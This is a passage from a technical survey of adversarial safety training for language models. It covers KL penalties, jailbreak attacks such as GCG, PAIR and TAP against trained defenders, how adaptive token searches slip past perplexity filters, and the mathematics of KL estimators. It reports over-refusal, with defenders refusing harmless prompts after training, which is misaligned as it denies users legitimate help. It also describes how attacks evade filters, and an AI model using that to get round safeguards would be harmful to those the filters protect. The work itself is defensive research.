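### KL on harmless conversations

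Latent adversarial training applies the ordinary-prompt anchor more directly. An optimizer, rather than an attacker that writes prompts, makes small changes to the defender's internal activations while the defender processes a harmful request, searching for the changes that make a harmful answer most likely. The defender then learns to refuse despite them.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 with a KL penalty on UltraChat, a dataset of harmless conversations. The penalty compares the original and trained models' probabilities for every possible next token, without perturbing the activations. It weights each token's difference in log probability by the original model's probability, as in self-distillation. For Llama 2, they had used ordinary supervised training on the UltraChat answers.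 They found the KL version generally worked better, and suggest that it helps most when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own.

In tests on Llama-3-8B, the method reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9% with little loss in ordinary performance. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 100% to 99.8%, and the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Liu and colleagues obtained very different results when they compared the method with Self-RedTeam on newer models.

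| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, latent adversarial training | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 13.8% | 86.4% | 22.8% |
| Attack success, DAN | 54.0% | 1.0% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Compliance, XSTest's harmless prompts | 92.4% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Compliance, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | 98.4% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 88.4% |
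| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 9.7 | 35.0 | 32.2 |

The Llama defender refused nearly every harmless XSTest prompt. One such prompt might ask how to kill a computer process. General conversations rarely resemble these prompts, so an anchor on UltraChat may do little to preserve the defender's answers to them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, but GPT-4 wrote those to match the training requests, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

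The collapse is weak evidence against KL penalties on harmless prompts in general. Liu and colleagues compared whole methods without varying the penalty, and they note that latent adversarial training is sensitive to details such as which layers to perturb. The recipe may have suited their models poorly. The collapse does show that a defender can pass one test of harmless requests and fail another almost completely.

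### Whether drift on the new task predicts forgetting

The main evidence against moving the anchor comes from research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on math, science questions or tool use, with either supervised training or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks much better than supervised training did.

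The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured only on prompts from the new task. A quadratic fit to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, the researchers constructed training labels that solved the new task with the least possible divergence. A network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which is evidence that the divergence helps cause forgetting.

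If the same relationship held for defenders, penalizing drift on attack prompts would also protect answers to ordinary ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that nobody can in practice measure drift on every earlier task, because there are too many.

Later results are less favorable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would explain only 27% of the variation, and models with a larger divergence did not always forget more. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports eight correlations, one for each combination of two models, two sets of new documents and two earlier skills. They ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, and three were negative. Each uses only a few trained models, so the individual values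 are unreliable, but they give little support to a general law linking KL divergence to forgetting.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.1 during supervised training on news-style documents. These are the results on a set of difficult math problems:

| Model | Original | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.2% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
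| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9% | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.7% | 71.9% | 70.3% |

The penalty prevented nearly all the loss in one model and little or none in the other three. Defenders usually learn by reinforcement learning on their own samples, which tends to cause less drift, so these failures may not fully carry over to them. Still, the failures make it risky to assume that a small divergence on attack prompts preserves the model's behavior on other prompts.

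Penalizing drift on text that represents earlier abilities worked more consistently. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on text that the model had generated itself almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The same penalty worked on text from another model's training data. Ordinary supervised training on that other text caused more forgetting than using no anchor, probably because the model also had to learn the new text. This favors anchoring a defender on answers it generated itself over answers by people or other models.

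The two anchors can also work better together than alone. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared a KL penalty, training on ordinary text alongside the new task, and both at once, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the combination gave the best results. With β = 0.01, it caused almost no forgetting and slowed learning slightly. With β = 0.001, the models learned the new task as well as unprotected models did and forgot less than a seventh as much. Self-RedTeam with self-distillation has the same structure, but Liu and colleagues report results for only one value of β.

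### Abilities that the prompts leave out

Supporters of the usual penalty can reply that no collection of ordinary prompts covers everything a model can do. Marek and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. To avoid choosing prompts, they gave the model only the marker that begins a text and let it continue freely. The resulting texts resembled pretraining documents, such as a summary of a clinical trial, a retelling of Cinderella or the start of a computer program.

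That solution may not preserve the abilities a defender is most likely to lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that when models learned new documents, the skills that had improved most in post-training, such as instruction following, math and coding, declined most. Knowledge from pretraining mostly survived. Self-RedTeam's results fit this pattern, since MMLU scores did not change in any version of the 14B model while IFEval fell by 11 points. Free-running text that resembles pretraining data contains few examples of instructions and answers, and Marek and colleagues did not test whether it preserves instruction following.

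Prompts in chat format work better but still don't recover all of the lost performance. Self-distillation restored the three Qwen models' original AlpacaEval 2 scores, but it recovered only about a third to two thirds of the IFEval loss across the four models with ordinary safety training. Its prompts were general requests, and few may have imposed the kind of exact constraints that IFEval checks.

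Adversarial training can also make a model refuse requests that nobody would expect it to refuse. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) tested chat models on 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr-7B refused none of them before adversarial training, but refused 217 after one form of it and 308 after another. Evaluators who compare only the probabilities of the answer options would miss these refusals.

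If the ordinary prompts leave out much of ordinary use, that is a reason to choose them carefully. A penalty on attack prompts has the same problem at least as much, since attack prompts cover even less of ordinary use. The most useful prompts to add are probably harmless requests that resemble attacks, which are the usual remedy for over-refusal. Anchoring on these prompts also interferes most with safety training, because the defender has to treat a harmless request differently from a similar harmful one.

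Better coverage may not be enough for a small model. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, until it had almost no spare capacity. Even with a KL penalty on its earlier text, the model could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model of the same size with much less pretraining could learn Spanish without that loss. Most of their experiments used models of this scale, so it is unknown how soon a defender with billions of parameters would reach such a limit.

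## What defenders trained on readable attacks do against unreadable ones

Anchoring a defender to a reference model on ordinary prompts mainly protects the abilities those prompts exercise. Attack training has a similar limit, because the defender trains only on attacks its attacker writes, and both a KL penalty and a rule against gibberish keep those attacks readable. Someone who wants to misuse the model can still send an unreadable string. The risk depends on how much of the resistance learned from readable attacks carries over to unreadable ones, and on whether a perplexity filter can stop the attacks the defender doesn't resist.

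The standard source of such strings is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the gradient-based token search introduced earlier, which adds them to harmful requests.

### Three attacks on two trained defenders

Paulus and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and TAP against the original models, Self-RedTeam's defenders and their own AdvGame defenders. GCG searched for new strings against each defender. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench.

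| Defender | PAIR (readable) | TAP (readable) | GCG (usually unreadable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame trained its defenders against attackers held to natural language, but they still gained some protection against GCG, whose success fell by 59% on Qwen and 43% on Llama. The success of readable attacks fell more, by 74% to 84%. GCG therefore succeeded about two to three and a half times as often against AdvGame's defenders as the readable attacks did.

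AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam disappeared on GCG. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded five times as often against Self-RedTeam's defender as against AdvGame's, but GCG succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame's. HarmBench's test set has 320 requests, so the two defenders' GCG results differ by six requests on Qwen and three on Llama, too few to rank them.

In Self-RedTeam's results on Qwen, training cut GCG's success by 62% but that of PAIR, a readable attack, by only 17%. This also suggests that resistance to GCG is not simply a weaker form of resistance to readable attacks, possibly because GCG usually leaves the harmful request undisguised, so a defender that refuses plain requests more firmly is harder for its search to overcome. Consistent with this explanation, Liu and colleagues report that their training cut the success of HarmBench's plain harmful requests on this model from 16.3%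 to 4.4%. If this explanation is right, training on better disguised attacks would add little protection against GCG.

The attacks in this comparison differ in their access to the defender as well as in readability. GCG uses the defender's gradients, while PAIR and TAP use only its replies, so GCG might have done better even if limited to readable text. AutoDAN is a partial check because it optimizes its prompts but keeps them readable. Self-RedTeam cut AutoDAN's success by 13%, 40% and 38% on the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and PAIR's by 50%, 39% and 51%. The benefit was smaller against AutoDAN on two of the three models, so part of GCG's remaining success may come from the strength of its search. A cleaner test would run a gradient search restricted to readable text against AdvGame's defenders.

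### Putting unreadable text into training

*MixAT* (2025) trains defenders on paraphrased attacks combined with small continuous changes to the model's internal representation of the text. These defenders resisted most prompt-based attacks almost perfectly but were slightly more vulnerable to GCG, which produces unreadable text. Making GCG samples 10% of the training mix improved resistance to GCG and left usefulness and resistance to other attacks about the same.

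Changes to internal representations need not correspond to any readable prompt, so they may themselves cover some unreadable attacks. That would fit Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that latent adversarial training nearly eliminated GCG's success.

The main obstacle to adding GCG is the compute it needs. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, needed 50 hours on one A100 GPU to run GCG on 67 requests, or about 45 minutes each. Self-RedTeam draws on 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful. Running GCG on a tenth of the harmful ones at the same speed would take about 970 GPU-hours, more than the 768 that AdvGame's training may use in total. Newer GPUs are faster, but strings found against an early version of the defender may stop working as it learns, so the search would have to continue throughout training.

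### The standard reply: a perplexity filter

Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable attacks to perplexity-based classifiers, citing an early study by Alon and Kamfonas. The study used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or text in other languages. Because GCG prompts are long, the researchers trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Including length helps the classifier avoid flagging harmless short phrases, but it may still flag a long, harmless message in a language that GPT-2 models poorly.

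Later filters have the same difficulty. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter that developers can add to their systems, reports a false-positive rate of 0.04% on a set of ordinary prompts but warns of significantly more false positives on code and non-English text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) replaces the neural language model with counts of short token sequences from mostly English text, and reports separate rates by language.

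| Filter | Ordinary text | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter tested in 2023, as reported by Alon and Kamfonas | AlpacaEval requests | about 7% |
| NVIDIA, default threshold | mixed prompts without jailbreaks | 0.04% |
| N-gram filter | English | 0.3% |
| N-gram filter | Finnish | 68.7% |

If one prompt in 10,000 is a GCG attack, a false-positive rate of 0.04% means the filter rejects about four ordinary prompts for each attack it could catch. At 7%, it rejects about 700. A filter that works for English-speaking users may therefore be unusable for Finnish speakers. The false-positive rate for code could be similarly high, but neither Alon and Kamfonas nor NVIDIA measured it separately.

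### How much the threshold matters

NVIDIA's filter catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts at its default perplexity threshold of 1,845.65. But NVIDIA set that threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch new attacks.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench. Of 100 GCG prompts, 62 passed the filter. Against Llama-3-8B, 13 of the 100 succeeded without the filter and 10 succeeded with it. This filter scores the whole prompt, whereas NVIDIA's scores the beginning and end separately, which makes a short stretch of gibberish harder to hide.

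Perplexity separates GCG strings from fluent attacks. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from GCG and three methods that write more fluent text, then removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. The remaining counts are consistent with a pool of 1,040 prompts per method. If that was the pool size, 827 of the 832 removed prompts came from GCG. A deployed filter has a harder task because it must also separate GCG strings from all the legitimate text that users send.

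### Attacks that stay fluent

Perplexity filters do almost nothing against readable attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, using six models. The detector flagged none of the prompts in the resulting 3,000 records. The measured attack success rate was 13.3% without the filter and 11.5% with it, but this difference must be noise because the filter never blocked anything. Every AutoDAN and TAP prompt also passed in tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues.

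The trained defender is supposed to handle readable attacks, so these failures don't count against dividing the work between training and a filter. But they mean the filter provides no backup where training falls short. For example, 42% of DAN prompts still succeeded against AdvGame's Llama defender.

NVIDIA's second rule flags prompts with a high ratio of length to perplexity, which many long, fluent jailbreaks have. At its default setting, the rule detects 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of other prompts, so likelihood is a poor guide to harmful intent in readable text.

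A token search that accounts for the filter is the more serious problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) added a perplexity constraint to the search. The resulting attacks almost always passed a filter that averaged over the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that checked each stretch of text separately. A stronger constraint made the attacks ineffective, which suggested at the time that a string could hardly be both fluent and harmful.

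In later tests, the n-gram filter reduced ordinary GCG's success rate to nearly zero, but a version of GCG adapted to stay under the filter's threshold succeeded 24% of the time on average, compared with 28% for GCG without a filter. In another test, adapted GCG succeeded 62% of the time against three filters at once and 90% of the time with no filters.

These figures suggest roughly how much a filter might help AdvGame's Qwen defender, which GCG beats 25.3% of the time. A filter that stops 49 of 50 attacks, whether or not they would have worked, would reduce that rate to about 0.5%. If the attacker adapts to the filter and keeps 24/28 of its success, the rate would be about 22%. The estimates combine results from different models and filters, so only the contrast between them is informative. A direct test would put a filter in front of AdvGame's defender and let a token search adapt to both.

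### The condition for dividing the work

Training and filtering together cover every attack only if the filter rejects whatever the attacker's penalty kept out of training. Suppose training covers attacks up to a perplexity of P, and the filter rejects prompts above F. F must be no higher than P, because otherwise a prompt with a perplexity between the two would pass the filter and reach a defender that was never trained on anything like it.

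Current settings probably leave a wide gap between the perplexity of training attacks and the threshold for flagging a prompt. Self-RedTeam's training attacks have an average perplexity of 24.74 under the base model, while NVIDIA's threshold is 1,845.65 under GPT-2-large. The scoring models differ, and some attacks score above the average, but neither point probably explains a 75-fold difference.

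A KL penalty makes prompts gradually less worthwhile as they become more unusual, rather than excluding them at a fixed cutoff P. A 20-token attack with a perplexity of 1,000 under the reference attacker has a log probability of about −138, compared with −64 at a perplexity of 25. With an explicit penalty, the less likely prompt needs 7.4 more units of reward to be equally worthwhile at β = 0.1, and 0.74 more at β = 0.01. The attacker will therefore seldom write such prompts, but a filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,845 would let them through if it assigned them a similar perplexity.

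Lowering F to match training would reject too much ordinary text. For example, the earlier question about an obscure village has a perplexity of 46, so it would fail a threshold of 25.

The alternative is to raise P by using the deployed filter as the attacker's only fluency rule. The attacker would earn no reward for prompts that the filter rejects and receive no penalty for unusual prompts that pass, so training would allow the same prompts as deployment.

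For this to work, the attacker's rule and the filter must also measure the same thing. Suppose the attacker's rule excludes any prompt with a burst of random tokens, while the filter averages perplexity over the whole prompt. The filter would accept the earlier example of eight random tokens among 192 fluent ones, although training never included such a prompt. A filter that checks ten tokens at a time would find a stretch with a perplexity of about 240,000 and reject the prompt.

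A shared boundary determines which attacks the attacker may write, but a fluent model will rarely sample the strangest prompts that pass the filter. Developers could include these prompts in training by taking a small share of the attacks from a token search limited to prompts that pass the same filter. This would extend *MixAT*'s approach to the attacks most likely to get past the filter, but it would take at least as much compute as GCG.

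## How large the penalty is: coefficients, units and estimators

Published penalty coefficients for attackers and defenders range from 0.001 to more than 0.4, but a larger coefficient does not always mean a stronger penalty. The coefficient, β, sets how much reward offsets one unit of divergence, and each system measures reward on its own scale. Systems also differ in how they add up the divergence over tokens, how they estimate it, and where the penalty enters the update.

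### Converting α to β

Perez and colleagues minimized α times the KL divergence plus (1 − α) times the actor-critic loss. Dividing both terms by (1 − α) leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the usual form, with

β = α / (1 − α)

The α values of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 that Perez and colleagues tried therefore correspond to β values of about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67, if both terms are summed over tokens in the same way. AdvGame uses a β of 0.1 and Self-RedTeam uses 0.01, so the weakest of the three penalties appears to be about four times as strong as AdvGame's and 43 times as strong as Self-RedTeam's.

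The KL coefficients can't be compared directly across these papers because the rewards are too different. If the classifier gives a reply a probability p of being offensive, the attacker in Perez et al. earns −log(1 − p), which is 0.7 at 50%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. AdvGame's implied reward is measured in the judge's log odds. AdvGRPO's judge gives scores from 0 to 1, which the method then rescales to a standard deviation of one. In Self-RedTeam, the defender gains a fixed amount r_harm for a safe answer and loses the same amount for an unsafe one, with further rewards for refusing correctly and for correct formatting.

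Dividing a typical improvement in reward by β gives the extra KL divergence that the improvement can offset, measured in nats (the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). The table includes the financial-services attacker that Liu, Kemik and colleagues trained.

| System | β | Improvement in reward | Divergence it offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, α = 0.4 | 0.67 | offensiveness rises from 50% to 99%: 3.9 | 5.9 nats |
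| Perez and colleagues, α = 0.3 | 0.43 | the same: 3.9 | 9.1 nats |
| AdvGRPO, attacker | 0.1 | one standard deviation: 1 | 10 nats |
| AdvGRPO, defender | 0.05 | one standard deviation: 1 | 20 nats |
| Liu, Kemik and colleagues | 0.02 | one standard deviation, if that is 0.4 before rescaling: 0.8 | 40 nats |
| AdvGame | 0.1 | the judge prefers one answer 99% of the time: 4.6 | 46 nats |
| Self-RedTeam | 0.01 | from an unsafe to a safe answer, if r_harm is 1: 2 | 200 nats |

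The choice of a typical improvement is partly arbitrary, so only large differences in the last column mean much. AdvGame uses the same β as AdvGRPO's attacker, but a typical improvement offsets more than four times as much divergence in AdvGame. The coefficients for AdvGRPO's attacker and the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained at α = 0.3 differ by a factor of four, but their penalties are about equally strong by this measure.

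### Rescaled rewards

When a method divides rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty, the penalty's relative strength changes during training. In terms of the judge's original scores, AdvGRPO's effective coefficient is roughly β times the standard deviation of the scores within a group. For the attacker, this is 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.4, and 0.005 when it is 0.05. The penalty is weakest when the attacks in a group score almost the same, because dividing by a small standard deviation turns small differences in score into large differences in reward.

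Liu, Kemik and colleagues add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it. Their effective coefficient is 0.01 at a standard deviation of 0.4 and 0.003 at 0.05, so it varies by a factor of about three. Without the added 0.1, it would vary by a factor of eight.

Liu and colleagues avoid this effect in Self-RedTeam by subtracting the penalty from the reward before rescaling the result. Both parts are divided by the same number, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward stays at β. This order causes a different problem when all the rewards are equal.

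### A short attack and a long answer

Suppose an attack has 20 tokens, an answer has 500, and the log ratio between the trained model and its reference averages 0.1 per token in both. The log ratios then sum to 2 for the attack and 50 for the answer. At β = 0.1, a penalty on the sum subtracts 0.2 from the attacker's reward and 5 from the defender's, while a penalty on the mean subtracts 0.01 from each. For a penalty on the sum to subtract the same amount from both rewards, the defender's β would have to be 1/25 of the attacker's.

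This is consistent with the earlier result that a given β restrains an attacker more than a defender. A defender that only switches from complying to refusing changes mainly the first few tokens, and its divergence can be as low as 4.6 nats. A long answer incurs a large KL penalty when the defender's wording drifts throughout. Hidden reasoning lengthens the text further, and Self-RedTeam allows up to 2,048 tokens per turn.

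Averaging the KL penalty over tokens instead of summing it changes the meaning of β only when the reward is not divided by the same number. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide both terms by the number of tokens in the batch, so the reward is still weighed against the summed divergence of the whole text, even though the printed formula shows an average. Liu, Kemik and colleagues divide both terms by the length of each attack, which gives short attacks more influence on the update but does not change the relative weight of reward and penalty within any one attack.

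AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, also uses the total log probability of each answer in its loss, without normalizing for length. A long answer can therefore reach a given log ratio through much smaller changes per token than a short one.

### When every attack fails

The penalty usually goes in either the reward or the loss. Self-RedTeam subtracts it from the reward as β times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end of the text, then normalizes the results for each role to mean zero and standard deviation one. AdvGRPO normalizes the rewards alone and adds the penalty to the loss afterwards.

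The difference is largest when every attack earns the same reward. Suppose β = 0.01 and four attacks all fail, each earning −1. For simplicity, the table normalizes only the values at each attack's first token, where the sum covers the whole text.

| Log ratio of the whole attack | Reward minus penalty | Self-RedTeam's normalized value | Value from the reward in AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.005 | +1.34 | 0 |
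| 1.0 | −1.010 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.015 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −1.020 | −1.34 | 0 |

When every attack in a batch fails, normalization in Self-RedTeam's arrangement multiplies the tiny differences in penalty by about 180. The update is then as large as if some attacks had succeeded, and it favors the attacks that have moved least from the reference. Lowering β to let a struggling attacker explore would not help on such a batch, since a β of 0.001 would give almost the same normalized values.

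In AdvGRPO's arrangement, only the pull toward the reference remains, and it can undo some of what the attacker has learned. The pull is proportional to β. For a token with a log ratio of 0.1, the pull has a weight of about 0.0095 at β = 0.1, around a hundredth of the weight from a typical success or failure. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales updates by the size of recent gradients, could make the pull's effect larger than this comparison implies.

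Neither case should be common in the full systems. Self-RedTeam normalizes over a batch of different prompts, so a few successes are enough to restore the proper scale. If 5% of attacks succeed and the reward for success is 2 higher than for failure, the standard deviation is about 0.44, and the largest penalty difference in the table shrinks from 2.7 normalized units to 0.03. AdvGRPO's attacker also receives a graded score for the quality of its prompts, and this score usually varies even when all the attacks fail.

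### Two ways to estimate the divergence

No one can add up the KL divergence over every possible text, so training estimates it from samples. The simplest estimator, often called k1, is the log ratio of the sampled token:

k1 = log( π / π_ref )

The KL divergence is the expected value, over the policy's samples, of the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that estimating it by averaging this log-ratio over a finite set of samples has high variance and can give a negative result, although the true divergence is never negative. The paper's alternative computes the divergence over all possible next tokens at each step, not only the sampled one.

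A cheaper alternative comes from a blog post. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained how to get an unbiased estimate with low variance. The result, known as k3, uses the inverse ratio r = π_ref / π:

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The average of r over the policy's samples is 1, so the added r − 1 averages to zero and leaves the mean unchanged. It also ensures that k3 is never negative. In the three-token example from the beginning, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimates are:

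| Sampled token | Trained probability | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.625 | +0.470 | 0.095 |
| b | 0.1 | 3 | −1.099 | 0.901 |
| c | 0.1 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.554 | 0.243 |

k3 has less than half the spread of k1 here. The advantage can disappear when the policy has moved far from the reference. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, then r is 500. On the rare occasions when the policy samples that token, k3 is about 493, while k1 is −6.2.

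### The gradient of k3 points toward a different divergence

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good update. When k3 is part of the loss, as in AdvGRPO, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and differentiates only the formula. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Changing the policy's parameters changes r by −r · ∇log π, because π is in the denominator. It changes −log r by ∇log π.
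2. The gradient of k3 is therefore (1 − r) · ∇log π.
3. Averaged over fresh samples from the policy, the first part, ∇log π, is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one.
4. In the second part, π · r equals π_ref, so the average is −Σ π_ref · ∇log π. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Training therefore follows the gradient of the divergence averaged over the reference's samples, although the estimator measures the divergence averaged over the policy's. By the same argument, k1 has no effect on average when placed in the loss, because its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples.

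Tang and Munos derive both results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) repeats them for language models that generate text by gradual refinement. Papers define "reverse KL" differently, so comparing them requires checking the formulas. Tang and Munos use the term for KL(π_ref ‖ π), while others use it for KL(π ‖ π_ref).

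These are the average gradients for the three-token example, with one adjustable score per token. A positive number means the penalty lowers the token's score.

| Token | Intended gradient | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.219 | +0.300 | 0 | −0.081 |
| b | −0.130 | −0.200 | 0 | +0.070 |
| c | −0.089 | −0.100 | 0 | +0.011 |

Using k1 in the reward gives the intended gradient, but using k3 gives the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the penalty rewards the policy for increasing the second divergence. In the example, this pushes the policy further toward token a, which it already favors too much.

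### What the reversal changes for attackers and defenders

The opposite divergence has a different optimum. With R for the reward, Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The familiar optimum reduces the probability of low-reward texts exponentially as β shrinks. This one reduces it only in rough proportion to β.

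Suppose a defender's reference model gives an unsafe answer half the time, and a safe answer earns a reward of 1 while an unsafe one earns 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal defender gives an unsafe answer with a probability of about two in a billion under the intended penalty, but 2.4% if the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

For an attacker, the same property preserves more variety. In the earlier example, eight strategies were equally common and one earned 0.5 more than the others. With the intended penalty at β = 0.1, the best strategy became about 150 times as common as each alternative. With the opposite divergence, the ratio is 34, and the best strategy accounts for 83% of attacks instead of 95%. The second calculation is closer to what AdvGRPO optimizes, and it still predicts an attacker that mostly repeats one strategy.

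These predictions are less reliable for real training because AdvGRPO applies k3 at each token, given the text the policy has generated so far. Tang and Munos point out that such a loss ignores how one token affects the divergence at later tokens. Its average gradient resembles that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction at each token, but it is not the gradient of any divergence between whole texts.

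Much of the extra pull may also never occur in a finite run. If a policy gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives each 0.5, k3 in the loss pushes the rare token's probability back up, on average, 72 times as hard as the intended penalty does. Nearly all of this push comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains the token. AdvGRPO and the method of Liu, Kemik and colleagues also limit the overall size of each gradient, which reduces the effect of such a sample when it does appear.

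The derivation also requires samples from the current policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues take two gradient steps on each batch, so the second step uses texts from a slightly older policy. Liu, Kemik and colleagues remove near-duplicates before training, which underrepresents the texts that the attacker writes most often. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

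### Tests of the estimators

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with fresh samples and several values of β.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct on average | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable in some runs |
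| k3 in the reward | biased | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward fits the calculation above, where that combination pushes the policy away from the reference. With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and Llama became unstable at every value except 0.1. A large β did not prevent instability, because the term added noise without consistently pulling the policy toward the reference. The combination with the correct gradient produced models that did better both on math and on science questions outside the training task.

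These results favor Self-RedTeam's choice of k1 in the reward, before normalization. They do not show that AdvGRPO's choice of k3 in the loss is harmful, since k3 trained stably there and the experiments used math problems with known answers, which lack an opponent and a fallible judge. The ranking may also depend on the type of model. In the text refinement experiments, only a third estimator, half the squared log ratio, gave stable training when differentiated in the loss. Tang and Munos show that this estimator gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence but has the correct gradient for a single draw.

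### Sweeps and KL targets

The most common way to choose β is to try several values, as Perez and colleagues did with α. Because the best value depends on reward scale, text length and estimator, a sweep in one system gives little guidance for another. In joint training, the attacker's β affects the attacks the defender trains on, and the defender's β affects which attacks earn reward, so a sweep that changes both together cannot separate their effects.

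Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that aims at a chosen KL divergence instead of a fixed β. After each batch, it computes the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 · e. With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 15, e would be 0.5, so the limit applies and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double after about 35 updates.

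A target in nats doesn't depend on the reward scale, but what it allows per token depends on text length. Ten nats is 0.5 per token in a 20-token attack and 0.02 per token in a 500-token answer. The controller also behaves differently from a fixed β when the opponent changes. If the defender learns to block every attack, a fixed penalty gradually returns the attacker to its reference. A controller would instead lower β until the attacker was back at the target distance, even if moving there earned no reward. That might help an attacker that needs to explore, but it would let an already safe defender drift for no benefit.

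### DiveR-CT's adaptive weights

The attacker-training method DiveR-CT sets limits on outcomes instead. It maximizes the novelty of attacks subject to thresholds for how unsafe the responses are and how much the prompts resemble gibberish. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the attacker violates the constraint and falls toward zero while it complies. In a standard version of this method, the update is

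new weight = max( 0, old weight + η · (measured value − limit) )

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If the limit on average gibberish probability is 5%, the measured value is 15% and η is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.05 in one update.

A threshold on gibberish is easier to interpret than a coefficient because a researcher can state the acceptable amount directly, but the limits apply to averages, so a few unreadable prompts can pass if the rest are very readable. Once the attacker meets the success threshold, training no longer rewards stronger attacks, so this threshold suits a search for varied weaknesses better than a search for the most dangerous one.

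### How much divergence a judge can tolerate

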